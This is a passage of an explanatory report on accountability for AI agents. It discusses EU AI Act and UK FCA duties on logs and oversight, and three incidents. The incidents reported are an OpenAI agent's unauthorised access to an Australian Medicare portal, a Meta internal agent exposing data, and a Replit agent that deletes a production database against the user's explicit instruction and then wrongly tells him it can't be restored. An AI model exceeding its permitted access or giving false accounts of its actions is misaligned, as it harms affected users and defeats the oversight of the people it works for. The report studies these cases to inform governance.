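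Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random teams, and the results matched the formulas every time. As they acknowledge, this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real deployments. They suggest assigning responsibility to groups. The law already does something similar under joint and several liability, where a court can hold each of several defendants liable for an entire loss and leave them to divide it among themselves. The theorem is weak evidence that accountability for present agents is impossible, but it is a good reason to write such arrangements into contracts before an accident.

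### What the law and regulators require

The EU AI Act divides duties mainly between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Four articles set rules on logs and oversight for the systems that the Act classifies as high-risk:

| Article | Duty | What it leaves open for a chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | How to join the logs of different systems |
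| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Who stops a run that crosses several providers' systems |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months | How an investigator gets logs that another firm controls |
| 26 | The deployer must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Which deployer oversees the whole run if several firms take part |

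Article 26 deals directly with the powerless approver by requiring the deployer to choose someone with authority. But the logs need not show who that person was. Article 12 requires the names of the people who verified a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Article 25 helps a little with split logs by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

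The Act would probably not impose these duties on the invented company, because paying suppliers isn't on its list of high-risk uses. It would cover an agent that ranked job applicants. The EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that many companies lack the monitoring systems such rules depend on, so they may need the extra time.

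In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, these firms had no clear route for raising them or challenging decisions. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability, like the missing owner in the invented company.

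Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the examples also cover third-party tools and tools built into other products. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. Naming both prevents a firm from pointing only to the most junior person involved.

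The FCA's 24 November guidance deals with agents more directly. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if someone else supplies the system, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, how to recognise the agent, what it has permission to do, and what liabilities they would take on. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports.

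A company that only pays its own suppliers is probably not a regulated firm, so most of this would fall on its bank. The bank might therefore ask for the kind of signed permission that B carries. But the guidance gives less detail on how to divide a loss when one firm's agent deals with another's. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA plans to develop a framework for agent identity, delegated authority and accountability with industry and AI developers. It also wants firms to report both near-misses and significant failures.

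Firms may still have little experience with agents that make payments without human involvement. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The survey describes the participating firms, not the whole sector.

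The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standards and research but doesn't regulate companies. Rao and colleagues noted the lack of standard agent identifiers in a NIST report, but the report creates no duty to name an owner or share logs with an injured party.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. The site, run by the government agency Services Australia, publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

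Documents released in parliament make it possible to follow the delay closely. These dates, in Australian time, come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| Date | Event | Days since the act |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
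| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the problem and take the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the act to 18 June, the date in California, which gives 84 days between the act and the email. The gap is 83 days if both are dated in the same time zone.

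OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. It emailed the report to an address meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Services Australia initially rated the incident as low-impact, which may help explain why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said it had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had considered the matter technical and contacted their technical counterparts.

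Kwon agreed that without the email, the breach might not have been discovered at all. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government learned of the breach only when OpenAI reported its own agent. This is a strong argument for mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering and OpenAI says it would welcome.

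OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review it began after the Hugging Face attack. By October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He said this let the company warn the state of New South Wales of another incident within 48 hours. This is one case, described by the company itself, but it suggests how much time monitoring during a run can save.

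The four questions have different answers here too. The agent that acted was an internal one without the usual public safeguards. OpenAI had authorised the agent's research but not the access. OpenAI could have stopped the agent, and Services Australia could have protected an old system better. Services Australia had to investigate and repair the site, although it had no part in the run. OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing. In early October, the government was still considering whether the access had broken Australian law.

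### Two other incidents

In a much shorter incident at Meta in March 2026, an internal agent exposed data for two hours. Srikumar and Nguyen don't say who noticed, whether Meta told the affected users, or who accepted responsibility. A fast response limits the damage but doesn't by itself make anyone answerable to the people whose data were exposed.

The deletion of a production database in July 2025 is a clearer case of a vendor accepting responsibility. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the database, which held the live data his application depended on, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he later found that it could.

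| Incident | Act | Noticed | Affected party informed | Who accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 10 September | OpenAI, through its chief strategy officer |
| Meta's internal agent | March 2026 | After two hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| Replit's agent | July 2025 | Soon afterwards, by the user | He found out himself | Replit, through its chief executive |

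Lemkin could complain quickly because he was watching the agent and knew which company supplied it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly within days and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin had started the task, but no control enforced his instruction not to change anything. Replit could add such a control, so it was the right party to answer for the lack of one.
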